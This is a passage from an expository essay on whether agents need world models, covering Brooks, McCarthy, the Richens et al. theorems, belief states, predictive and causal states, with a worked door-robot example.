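The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had already shown how little machinery such behaviour may need. In *Vehicles* (1984), he imagined carts with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each rear wheel. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, a light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, and the cart swings towards the light and speeds up. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the cart turns away. Someone watching might say that the first cart is attacking the light and the second is afraid of it. Neither cart stores the light's position, so neither can keep steering by the light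 once a screen hides it. The wiring works because light is stronger nearby and because unequal wheel speeds turn a cart, but the cart doesn't use either fact to make predictions.

Randall Beer's agents were less transparent, because he evolved them instead of designing them. In simulations published in 2003, an agent slides left and right while objects fall towards it, and must catch circles and avoid diamonds. A few distance sensors feed a small neural network, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the network's connections over many generations. The best agent moved under the object and scanned back and forth across it before staying put or moving away. Beer explained this behaviour by analysing how the network, the body and the falling object affect one another over time, without identifying a part of the network that stands for "circle".

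Virgo and colleagues cite both men's work as apparent counterexamples to the claim that every good regulator must be a model. They place many such systems between the doorstop and the detective, because the systems' internal states depend on the environment to some extent but the systems also rely on the environment for part of the regulation.

### How far the argument goes

All these agents had narrow tasks and could usually observe the facts that mattered. Dreyfus criticized explicit models, but he thought that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features mean. For example, a can was always something to collect. A theorem that Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 addresses whether the same approach could work for an agent with many different goals.

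In *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI*, McCarthy replied that robots without memory or inference cannot reach human-level intelligence, because too many important things "cannot be observed directly". Suppose, for example, that the door robot has no door sensor and starts behind a closed door. If it also ignores the lamp and has no memory, every moment in room A looks the same to it, and it will never get out by always pushing or always moving. The best it can do is choose at random, pushing about 53% of the time, and it then takes 4.5 steps on average to reach room B. A robot that remembers whether its last action was a push can alternate between pushing and moving, which reduces the average to 2.5 steps. No robot without a door sensor can do better, even one that keeps a full belief state.

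Brooks can answer that the robot could use the lamp in place of memory, pushing when the lamp is red and moving when it is green. This also takes 2.5 steps on average if the lamp starts red, and 3.5 if it starts green. The world can store information for an agent, but only if something the agent can see happens to change in a useful way.

Sensing also shows the robot only the door's current state, not what a push *would* do, however often it looks. If pulling the door shut locked it permanently, a robot that could learn this only by trying would learn it too late. Brooks's point about models going stale applies mainly to records of the current state. The fact that pushes usually open the door stays true long after "the door is open" has become false, so the argument for frequent sensing doesn't count against storing a transition function. Shakey's designers combined a stored model with sensing.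 The robot corrected its model with new pictures and stopped by reflex when a whisker touched something.

Brooks called representations "the wrong unit of abstraction" for the bulkiest parts of an intelligent system, which leaves room for them in the other parts. *Brooks*, a set of lecture notes on his paper, argues that memory, reasoning and learning by being told all seem to require concepts, and therefore representations.

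An agent without an explicit model may still have an implicit one. The robot that alternates between pushing and moving contains no statement about the door, but its single bit of memory separates the two beliefs it ought to have: after a push the door is probably open, and after a failed move it is certainly closed. The bit is therefore a rudimentary representation of the door, though not much of a predictor, since alternating would be the best policy for any success rate above one half. McCarthy went further in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), writing that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Brooks replied to claims of this kind that such representations exist only "in the eye or mind of the observer". That seems fair for a thermostat, but whether it is true of a more complicated agent should be investigated by experiment.

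Brooks's argument establishes that an agent can do a task well in an ordinary, untidy building without anyone building a model into it. But an agent could still develop a model if training, rather than an engineer, determines what goes inside it.

Many reinforcement-learning agents now offer a test of whether explicit models are needed. In *model-free* training, rewards adjust the agent's policy directly, and no separate component is designed to predict what actions will do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examined a network trained this way on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make it unsolvable. The paper found that the network's internal activity encoded where it would later push the boxes, and that altering this activity changed its route. Shakey's programmers had to write out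 by hand what pushing a box does, but nobody did this for the Sokoban network.

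## Whether an agent that achieves many goals must have a model

The door robot has no reason to learn how often its pushes succeed if its only goal is to reach room B, but a wider range of goals would give it one. For example, if it sometimes had to bet on how many of its next ten pushes would open the door, it could not do well without knowing roughly how often pushes work. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) built on this idea to prove that if an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices determine the environment's transition function to within a known error. The theorem directly challenges Brooks's proposal to use the world as its own model.

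### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that its transition probabilities stay the same over time. The environment must also be *communicating*, which means that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent observes the whole state. The door robot's world meets these conditions, because the robot can always open the door, close it or change rooms. If the door could jam permanently, the theorem would not apply, because the robot could not return to a state where the door works.

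The simplest goals consist of a set of acceptable states and actions and a time for reaching one of them, which can be now, at the next step, or eventually, with no deadline. Simple goals can form a sequence, in which the agent must achieve each sub-goal before starting on the next. The number of sub-goals is the sequence's *depth*, n. For example, "Reach room B, then close the door, then return to room A" has a depth of three. A goal can also offer a choice of sequences. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that succeeds either by repairing a machine in a series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

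The agent chooses its actions without any randomness. Its *failure rate*, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less,

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it with probability at least 0.3. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent works inside, how it was trained or whether its preferences are rational.

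### Finding where the choice flips

Suppose we want to work out from the robot's choices how often pushes succeed. An attempt is a push in the state (A, closed, red), and it succeeds if the next state is (A, open, green). A pull then returns the robot to (A, closed, red) whether or not the attempt succeeded, so it can always make another.

We now give the robot a goal with two options. It can pull first and then succeed on *at most* k of ten attempts, or it can move first and then succeed on *more than* k of ten. The first action commits the robot to one of the options, and it tells us which. After that, the robot can only keep making attempts, and the number of successes, X, follows the binomial distribution for ten tries with a success probability of 0.8. These are the chances for some values of k:

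| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | More than 7 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 8 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | At most 9 |

As we raise k from zero, an optimal robot switches options at k = 8. Dividing 8 by ten gives an estimate of 0.8, without our having to watch any pushes. (One version of the procedure first subtracts a half from k, which gives 0.75 here but makes little difference when there are many attempts.) Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

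An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but it can't be far off. With δ = 0.5, it can choose the worse option only if that option's chance is at least half the better one's. The robot can therefore choose either option at k = 8, but at k = 7 it must choose the better one, because the worse option's chance is 0.32, less than half of 0.68. The switch must come at 8 or 9, so the estimate is 0.8 or 0.9.

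### How accurate the recovered model is

The general argument follows the same steps. Let p be the true probability, N the number of attempts and k* the value at which the agent switches. Both X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* must then have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), or the agent would have made a choice that its failure rate rules out. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then puts k* close to the expected number of successes, Np:

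|k* − Np| ≤ √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ))

Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the state and pushing and one for the result. The first action adds another, so N attempts make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Dividing by N and rewriting in terms of n gives the bound in the theorem, where p̂ = k*/N is the estimate:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the robot's pushes and n = 51, or 25 attempts, the error is at most 0.08 if δ = 0 and 0.11 if δ = 0.5. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which has only a tenth of the best possible chance at some goals, must encode the success rate to within 0.08 if it maintains that standard to a depth of 501. This is because the proportion of successes in a long series is rarely far from its average. Unless k is close to the average number of successes, one option is almost certain to fail, and even a poor agent has to avoid such options. Richens and colleagues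 prove that for small δ and large n the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, it is about 0.02 at n = 51 and δ = 0, so an estimate of zero is within the permitted error. An agent that treated the event as impossible would still make the best choice on every goal of this kind with up to 68 attempts, because at least one occurrence becomes more likely than none only at 69. Richens and colleagues infer that agents with limited goals need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. Such a model may be inadequate for an engineer whose main concern is a one-in-a-hundred fault. The estimates are exact for transitions that are certain or impossible, such as the lamp's change from red to green, because an agent with δ below 1 never chooses an option that has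 no chance of success.

### Agents with only immediate goals

A single attempt shows only whether an optimal agent's success rate is above or below one half. The agent's choices reveal even less if every goal must be achieved at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the policy of an agent optimal at all such goals places no limit on any transition probability.

To act well, this agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the wanted set of states. Its policy would also be optimal in any environment where every action has the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects. The proof also works without ties between actions. Suppose that 99% of the time the next state comes from a fixed distribution, regardless of the agent's action, and the rest of the time the environment behaves as before. The same actions are still best for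 every immediate goal, even though nearly all the probability now comes from a distribution that we can choose freely.

To achieve immediate goals, an agent has to rank its actions, while goals that involve repeated attempts require it to compare a probability with a number. Many of the tasks we give agents are immediate goals or close to it, and the theorem does not imply that an agent needs a model for those.

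### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents trained for each amount of experience. With goals built from a depth setting of 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 for the least experienced agents and 0.032 for the most experienced. Raising the setting to 600 barely changed either figure, which suggests that what the agents had learned was by then limiting the accuracy.

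The researchers also recorded the greatest depth at which each agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The error in the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, as the theorem's bound does. This is encouraging because the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. Each one failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1.

However, these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition function from its experience and planned with the estimate, although the procedure used only the resulting choices. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one.

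Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, provide evidence on that question from model-free agents that learn *Q-values*. The Q-value Q(s, a, g) is the total discounted reward that the agent expects for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If V(s′, g) is the value of the next state and r(s′, g) the reward for reaching it, accurate Q-values satisfy

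Q(s, a, g) = the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

Normally an agent uses experience of the environment to find Q. Letcher and colleagues take Q as given and solve for P.

For example, suppose the door robot gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in room B, and γ = 0.9. An optimal robot's value is 10 in room A with the door open and 8.78 with it closed. If x is the unknown chance that a push opens the door, then 8.78 = 0.9 × (10x + 8.78(1 − x)), which gives x = 0.8. We could not have worked out x from the robot's choices for this goal.

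One equation was enough here because we assumed that a push has only two possible results. Usually each state has its own unknown probability and each goal gives one equation, so an environment with chance in it may require as many goals as states. When every action has a single certain result, one goal is usually enough. The equations must also differ. If no reward depended on the lamp, the red and green states would have the same values, and more such goals would not reveal how the lamp behaves.

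In a grid of four connected rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from one goal when movement was certain, from four goals when wind disturbed it, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported. In simulations, the agents' performance and the accuracy of their recovered models had a rank correlation of 0.98. Their method needs more access than the original procedure because it uses the agent's values as well as its actions.

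### Agents that randomise or cannot see the whole state

The original theorem requires deterministic choices and a fully visible environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements, although each change has a drawback.

An agent that tosses a coin between the two options always has at least half the best possible chance of success, because one of the options must be the better one. It therefore achieves δ = 0.5 on these goals while knowing nothing about pushes. For agents that randomise, the extended theorem accordingly requires δ to be below one half. With N attempts, its bound is

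|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ), which grows without limit as δ approaches one half. For 25 attempts at the door and δ = 0, the bound is 0.15 instead of 0.08.

The result also extends to hidden states. Suppose every state of the door robot's world looks the same to the robot. We can still offer it the two options, and an optimal robot must still switch at the right value of k. After its first action, it can act at random. Since there is no deadline, it will eventually push in the state (A, closed, red) ten times, and each of those pushes has the usual chance of success. The robot never finds out which pushes counted, so it can achieve the goal without knowing it.

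Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive and says it happens because the goals refer to the true states. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state gave the same observation, all policies would do equally well and an optimal one would reveal nothing. A penalty for taking too long might also undermine the result, because acting at random would no longer be good enough. The extension therefore does not show that an agent in a partly hidden world has to keep track of what it can't see.

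It does show that, for the goals in the original theorem, moving around competently is trivial and the only hard part is judging which of two events is more likely.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must handle. In the original procedure, "at most k successes" covers a huge number of sequences of success and failure. His version, for deterministic agents, only needs goals that offer two sequences, such as a run of successes or a run of failures. A perfect door robot prefers to try for seven successful pushes in a row (probability 0.21) over one failed push (0.20), but prefers one failed push over eight successes in a row (0.17). These two choices show that the success rate is between 0.797 and 0.812. In general, the method's error falls in proportion to (log n)/n.

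### New environments instead of new goals

All these results concern an agent that faces new goals in an unchanging environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt had earlier examined an agent whose goal stays the same while the environment changes. They concluded that such an agent must have learned what causes what.

In the earlier example of the shaking floor, one motor drives both the lamp and the shaking, so a robot that could see the lamp would know which way to lean. If someone swaps the coloured bulbs and tells the robot, it should now lean the other way for each colour, because the shaking still follows the motor. But if the lamp's colour had controlled the shaking, swapping the bulbs would have changed the shaking too, and the old rule would still work. The two arrangements produce the same observations until someone interferes, but they require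 different responses afterwards.

Richens and Everitt represent such facts with a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. They consider changes that set a variable to a value or transform it by a fixed rule, and random mixtures of these changes. The agent knows which change has occurred and makes a single decision. If it decides optimally after every such change, its decisions determine the network for all the variables that affect its success. To prove this, they gradually alter the mixture of changes and find where the best decision flips, much as the proof of the later theorem varies k.

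The result holds for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average, and so never affects which decision is best. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to its losses, and the diagram may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt demonstrated the recovery in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find good decisions after the changes.

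The theorem is seriously restricted because it applies only when the agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment on which its success depends. A robot that leans to compensate for a shift in the floor satisfies this condition, but one that opens a door to pass through it does not. The theorem covers prediction and classification but leaves out most of what we ordinarily call acting on the world.

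Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and argue that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal even if its transition function shows that two variables change together without showing whether one causes the other. In the shaking floor example, as long as the robot has no action that affects the bulbs, it can achieve every goal without knowing whether the lamp controls the shaking. If it could swap the bulbs itself, its transition function would include the results, and some goals would depend on them.

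This argument shows convincingly that an agent can achieve many goals without every kind of causal knowledge. The other half of the comparison is less well supported, because the 2024 theorem doesn't cover the action sequences that the 2025 theorem is about.

### How much competence is realistic?

The bound in the 2025 theorem depends on the agent's worst performance. If the agent fails completely at even one goal of depth n or less, δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Lu, Wu and colleagues criticise this reliance on the worst case in *World Models in Pieces* (2026), arguing that an agent in a large world can explore only a fraction of it, and so will be good at some things and bad at others.

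The critics support their criticism with a proof about deterministic policies that have no memory and choose actions from the current state and the goal. If such a policy is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse than δ allows. Depth would be a problem because an agent with 99% of the best chance at each of 100 independent stages has only 37% of the best chance overall. But the proof is weaker evidence than it appears. A policy without memory always takes the same action in the same state, so it must fail even at a short goal such as pushing in (A, closed, red) and later pulling in that state. The 2025 theorem allows agents to use their history and only requires competence up to a chosen depth.

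The practical objection is harder to dismiss because Richens and colleagues' own agents failed completely at some goals. Their paper partly answers it, since the proof doesn't use every goal. Recovering one transition probability requires the agent to be reliable only on a small family of either-or goals about that transition.

Lu and colleagues develop this into a test of one transition at a time. If the agent's failure rate is δ < 0.5 on suitable goals of depth n, their bound is

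|p̂ − p| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

The first term falls quickly as n grows. At n = 100 in the experiments, the new bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original. The second term doesn't depend on n, so for the door with δ = 0.2, the new bound never drops below 0.053, while the original eventually does. The test also needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass. It is therefore useful for auditing an agent mainly in environments the auditors already understand well.

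In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent took near-optimal routes to fetch the key and open the door, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. Its model of the maze was accurate in some parts and poor in others.

When an agent performs badly, we can't infer its model from its behaviour alone. Lu and colleagues prove that there is always a false environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. For example, a robot that never pushes a door may be bad at planning, or it may be planning well with a model in which pushing never opens the door.

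### Does the agent have the model or only determine it?

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) presented the theorem at a conference under the title *General agents need world models*, and the latest version replaces "need" with "contain". Neither word quite matches the proof, which shows that someone with access to the agent's policy can work out the transition function. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses a model to plan, or settled what it "knows" in any deeper sense.

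A robot could in principle answer our questions about the ten pushes from a stored list with one entry for each value of k. We can work out the estimate of 0.8 from the list, but the list does not contain that number, and the robot could not use the number to predict the next push. Such a robot has an implicit model of pushing only in the sense that we can recover one from its behaviour.

But lists soon become impractical. The door robot has 24 combinations of state and action, so 2²⁴ (about 17 million) different sets of them could serve as a single sub-goal, and the number of possible goals grows rapidly as sub-goals are combined. An agent with limited memory that handled all of them would have to compute its answers from something more compact than a list. It is plausible that an efficient agent would use a transition function, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

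The procedure for recovering the model uses only simple arithmetic and is the same for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, so the model's information comes from the agent's choices rather than from a freely chosen translation. Under Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator that always responds in the same way would count as a model, but an agent that always made the same choice would fail half of these goals.

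The kind of competence involved is somewhat circular, however. The goals in the proof are in effect questions about probabilities, so an agent that answers them well can be expected to encode those probabilities. The goals also force the agent to commit itself with its first action, before it can learn anything from the door. A robot that was merely told to reach room B could push the door a few times and see what happened. Brooks could reasonably reply that his robots were never meant to succeed at tasks that forbid them to look first. The theorem counts against his view only if we want agents that can carry out unfamiliar, many-step instructions without practice, as many AI developers do.

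Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and that this is a reason to build explicit models. The first claim is true if it means that a sufficiently general agent must end up with the information in a model. But this does not mean that a designer has to provide a separate component for that information, since Letcher and colleagues' agents learned accurate dynamics through model-free training.

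Those agents also show that an agent can have information without being able to use it on its own. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four target positions, without ever rewarding it for reaching a particular speed. The model they extracted from its Q-values was accurate enough to train new policies that reached target speeds almost optimally. The original agent had values only for positions, and an outside procedure had to turn them into a model that could be used for speed goals.

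## What makes a model comprehensive

A model is comprehensive for a stated range of predictions or goals if it keeps every distinction they depend on. The word "comprehensive" has no definite meaning until someone states that range. For example, the model that Letcher and colleagues extracted from their robot-arm agent covered more goals than the agent's own values did, but whether it was comprehensive depends on its intended use.

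In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes listed questions that an intelligent program should be able to answer from its model of the world. What will happen next in some aspect of the situation? What will happen if I do a certain action? What is 3 + 3? What does he want? Can I figure out how to do this, or must I get information from somewhere else? They acknowledged that the list was not fully representative and that they did not have one that was.

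### Three standards of adequacy

McCarthy and Hayes also proposed three standards for a representation. It is *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. For example, physicists can regard a gas as a huge number of moving particles and derive its thermal and electrical properties from this picture. But nobody measures the position of even one molecule in a real sample. We know the sample's temperature, pressure and so on.

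A representation is *epistemologically adequate* for a person or machine if they can use it in practice to express the facts they have. A list of particle positions can't in practice be used to express facts such as "John is at home" or "dogs chase cats". Ordinary language can express those facts, but it can't express what we know about how to recognise a particular face.

The last standard, *heuristic adequacy*, requires that the language be able to express the reasoning a problem-solver actually uses. McCarthy and Hayes proposed it tentatively and did not develop it much.

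The door robot's eight states are metaphysically adequate because its world has that form, but they are not epistemologically adequate for a robot without a door sensor. After a push, the robot has good reason to think the door is open, but none of the eight states means "the door is probably open".

### What a belief state covers

A belief state fills this gap by giving each of the eight states a probability. If b is the belief before the agent takes action a and observes o, the two steps that Zhu sets out combine into one formula for the new belief, b′:

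b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × the sum over s of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum is the prediction, and P(o | s′) is the correction. The sign ∝ means we then scale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the robot has a door sensor that is right 90% of the time. The robot starts behind a closed door and pushes once, so it predicts an open door with probability 0.8. The sensor then reads "open". The probability of an open door and a correct reading is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability of a closed door and a false reading is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The robot's belief that the door is open therefore rises to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97. A reading of "closed" would have lowered it only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

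The belief state is enough to answer every question about what the robot will observe in future. By the definition of a state, what happens next depends on the past only through the present state. So for any plan of action,

P(future observations | history, plan) = the sum over s of b(s) × P(future observations | s, plan)

The history affects the right-hand side only through b, so if two robots reach the same belief by different routes, any given plan has the same prospects for both. Neither will need its history later, because the update uses only the old belief, the action and the new observation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applies techniques from operations research to choosing the best actions in such domains.

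This guarantee depends on the agent having the correct transition function and sensor error rate. A robot unsure how often pushes succeed would also need a probability for each possible success rate. Zhu notes that history can then help even an agent that sees the whole physical state, because past transitions are evidence about the dynamics.

### Predictions instead of hidden states

A belief state is hard to learn because it refers to things the agent may never observe. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) pointed out that most uses of belief states assumed a perfect model of the dynamics. Methods that also tried to learn the dynamics worked only if the first estimates were roughly correct. They proposed describing the state entirely by predictions about what the agent would observe.

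A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "move, and find yourself in room B". The test's prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A *predictive state representation* is a set of tests whose predictions are enough to calculate the prediction of any other test.

For a robot in room A without a door sensor, let p be the predicted probability that it will find itself in room B if it moves. The predicted probability that it will find itself still in room A is then 1 − p. If the robot pushes before it moves, it will reach room B with probability p + 0.8(1 − p). After one push on a closed door, p is 0.8, so a second push before moving raises the probability of reaching room B to 0.96. These are the same numbers as before, but they now describe what the robot would see rather than the state of a door it can't see.

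Littman and colleagues proved that a model never needs more tests than the smallest hidden-state model has states. Each test has a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. When the hidden states are door open and door closed, the lists for the two tests that begin with "move" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The list for "push, then move, and find yourself in room B" is (1, 0.8), which is the first list plus 0.8 times the second. If there are n hidden states, each list has n entries, so at most n lists can be linearly independent, and every other list is a weighted sum of those. The same weights turn the predictions for the chosen tests into a prediction for any other test.

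An agent that instead remembers only its most recent actions and observations can't always make exact predictions. In an example from the paper, a system has five positions in a line. "Float" moves it one place left or right at random, except that it stays put when it would run off an end. "Reset" returns it to the right-hand end, and the agent observes a 1 only if the system was already there. The chance of observing a 1 on the next reset is 1 just after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats. No fixed length of memory always gives the exact chance, because the last reset may have happened before the memory begins. In this system, the agent can always calculate it from five predictions that it updates at every step.

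The proof shows that a compact set of predictions exists, but not that an agent can find it from experience. Littman and colleagues only speculated that such representations would be easier to learn.

### Causal states

James Crutchfield and Karl Young had published a related idea in 1989, for processes that an observer watches without acting on them. *Computational Mechanics* defines a *causal state* as a set of all the histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future. The alternating lamp has two causal states, one for histories ending in red and one for histories ending in green, so an observer has to store one bit. A repeatedly tossed coin is much harder to predict, but modelling it takes no memory. It has only one causal state, because its history makes no difference to the next toss.

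*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) describes a random string of digits in which 1s always come in blocks of even length. After an odd number of 1s, the next digit must be another 1, while after an even number it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last ten digits aren't always enough to predict the next one, because the current block may be longer than that. But an observer who has seen the block begin needs to remember only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

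Causal states predict as well as the complete history, and *Computational Mechanics* proves that any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well only subdivides the causal states. If a group contained histories from two causal states, its forecast would mix two different forecasts. Mixing different distributions raises entropy, so the forecast would be less certain than it could have been.

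Barnett and Crutchfield extended the definition to systems that receive inputs, such as an agent's actions. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every sequence of future actions. For the robot without a door sensor, all histories that end with a pull in room A under a red lamp belong to the same causal state, because the door is then certainly closed. Each push after that raises the probability that the door is open, first to 0.8, then to 0.96, 0.992 and 0.9984, and each of these probabilities needs its own causal state. The robot would therefore need infinitely many causal states to predict its world exactly, even though that world has only eight states.

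### The smallest model an agent could not tell from its world

People who test AI systems in simulated worlds want those worlds to run on little computing power. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how far testers can simplify a simulation without the system being able to notice. The title refers to the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, in which a computer sends a brain such plausible signals that the brain may not be able to tell where it is.

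An agent's *interface* is the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. An outcome can include a reward as well as an observation. Many different world models can produce the same interface, and no agent could tell them apart from its own experience. At one extreme, a model that records everything that has happened always works, but its memory grows without limit.

Merging interchangeable states will shrink a model but may not produce the smallest one. For example, suppose an agent has a box with two drawers and can put a coin in the first, the second, both or neither. Opening either drawer shows whether it holds a coin, then empties both. An ordinary model needs all four states, because any two of them differ in what the agent would find in at least one drawer. But for either drawer, the chance of finding a coin in the state "both" equals the chance in "first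 only" plus the chance in "second only" minus the chance in "neither". A model can therefore drop "both" and represent it by giving the other three states weights of 1, 1 and −1.

Rosas and colleagues report that a finite model can always reach the smallest possible number of states if it may use negative "probabilities" such as −1. Such a model is hard to interpret, and testers can't run it by picking hidden states at random, because no event can have a probability of −1.

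Rosas and colleagues prove that if a model's state must be something the agent could work out from its own history, there is a single smallest model. Its states are the causal states, and merging states reduces every other such model to it. Two agents with the same interface might explain their experience by quite different hidden worlds, but they will end up with the same model if both predict perfectly and discard every distinction that doesn't affect their predictions.

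Which model is smallest depends on what it is used for. Testers simulating the door robot's world need only eight states, because the simulator can keep track of whether the door is open. A robot that has to predict that world without seeing the door needs the infinite set. Both results require a perfect match, and Rosas and colleagues leave approximate versions to future work.

Even a model that no agent could distinguish from its world may be useless for questions about the past. Suppose two robots start in room A, each with an even chance that the door is open. One moves at once and reaches room B, while the other pushes first, then moves and also reaches room B. Both now know that the door is open, so if the lamp shows the same colour, their beliefs about the future are identical. But the first robot's door was certainly open at the start, while the probability that the second robot's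 door was open at the start is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Rosas and colleagues suggest that testers calculate *retrodictive* beliefs, which are beliefs about earlier states, to trace how an AI system got into a dangerous situation.

### Covering a range of goals

Most agents don't need a model that matches their whole interface. The door robot can see the lamp, but a four-state model without it is enough for every goal that concerns only the rooms and the door. But a customer might want a parcel to arrive in room B just as the lamp turns green. The lamp changes at every step, so if the door is open, a robot in room A should move at once when the lamp is red and wait one step when it is green, for instance by pushing the open door. This always works, but a robot whose model leaves out the lamp can't distinguish the two cases, so it will succeed only half the time if both colours are equally likely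 at the start.

We can call a model comprehensive for a set of goals if it merges two states only when every plan has the same chance of achieving each of those goals from both. Adding a goal never removes the need for a distinction, so a model for both "reach room B" and "stop when the lamp is green" has to represent the room, the door and the lamp. With enough goals, the model has to cover everything the agent can observe. Similarly, the robot that received cards in the morning had to remember its beliefs more precisely when the cards were more varied.

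The customer may ask for green after the robot is finished, so it is reasonable for a designer to keep a few features that no present goal requires if they take little memory. The lamp takes only one more bit. According to Zhu, the "world" in "world model" expresses the ambition to learn things that are useful across many environments and tasks. But Zhu adds that this doesn't require modeling every aspect of an environment, and that different models may cover different parts of it at different levels of detail.

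### Four kinds of question

Two models can include the same features and still support different kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example for the door robot | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Passive prediction | What will happen next if everyone behaves as usual? | Regularities in past observations |
| Results of one's own actions | What will happen if I pull? | The transition function |
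| Outside interventions | What will happen if someone swaps the lamp's bulbs? | The causes of things that the agent's actions don't affect |
| Counterfactuals | My push failed. Would a different push have worked? | The circumstances that decided the result |

Someone who watches a robot push closed doors and walk through open ones can learn to predict the robot very well. But if the robot never pulls a door, they have no evidence about what pulling would do. A transition function specifies what pulling would do, but it may not specify what happens when the bulbs are swapped. This is why Richens and Everitt's theorem about changing environments requires the agent to have causal knowledge.

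Answering counterfactual questions requires still more of a model. Suppose the robot has two arms, and a push with either one opens the door with probability 0.8. It pushes with the left arm and fails. Would the right arm have worked? If the two arms succeed or fail independently, the answer is yes with probability 0.8. If the failures happen because the latch jams at one step in five, whichever arm the robot uses, the answer is no. The transition function is the same in both cases, so a robot could predict the probability of every action's outcomes perfectly and still be unable to answer the question.

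McCarthy and Hayes gave a method for answering counterfactual questions when the model describes the world as a set of connected machines. Suppose we want to know whether a match would have lit if I had struck it yesterday. We take the state of the world at that time, cut the connection between my decisions and my body, and put in the signals for striking the match. We then work out what follows, which depends on such facts as whether the match was wet. A program could use such conclusions to learn from its mistakes.

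The same method defines "can". An agent can achieve something if some sequence of signals at the cut would bring it about, even if the agent won't produce that sequence. What an agent can do therefore depends on where we make the cut. If we cut at a person's joints, then by this definition he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. If we cut at an imagined "organ of will" that is separate from his knowledge, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number unless he knows it.

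The method also depends on how we divide the world into parts. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a Martian who watches a meeting and treats all the people's heads as one machine and all their bodies as another. They argued that dividing the scene into individual people is objectively better, because each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and continues to after the meeting ends.

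### An agent inside its world

All these definitions treat the agent as separate from its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this to playing a video game. The player can in principle hold the whole game in mind, and he doesn't have to think about himself because he isn't in it. A real agent is part of the world it is trying to model and is smaller than that world.

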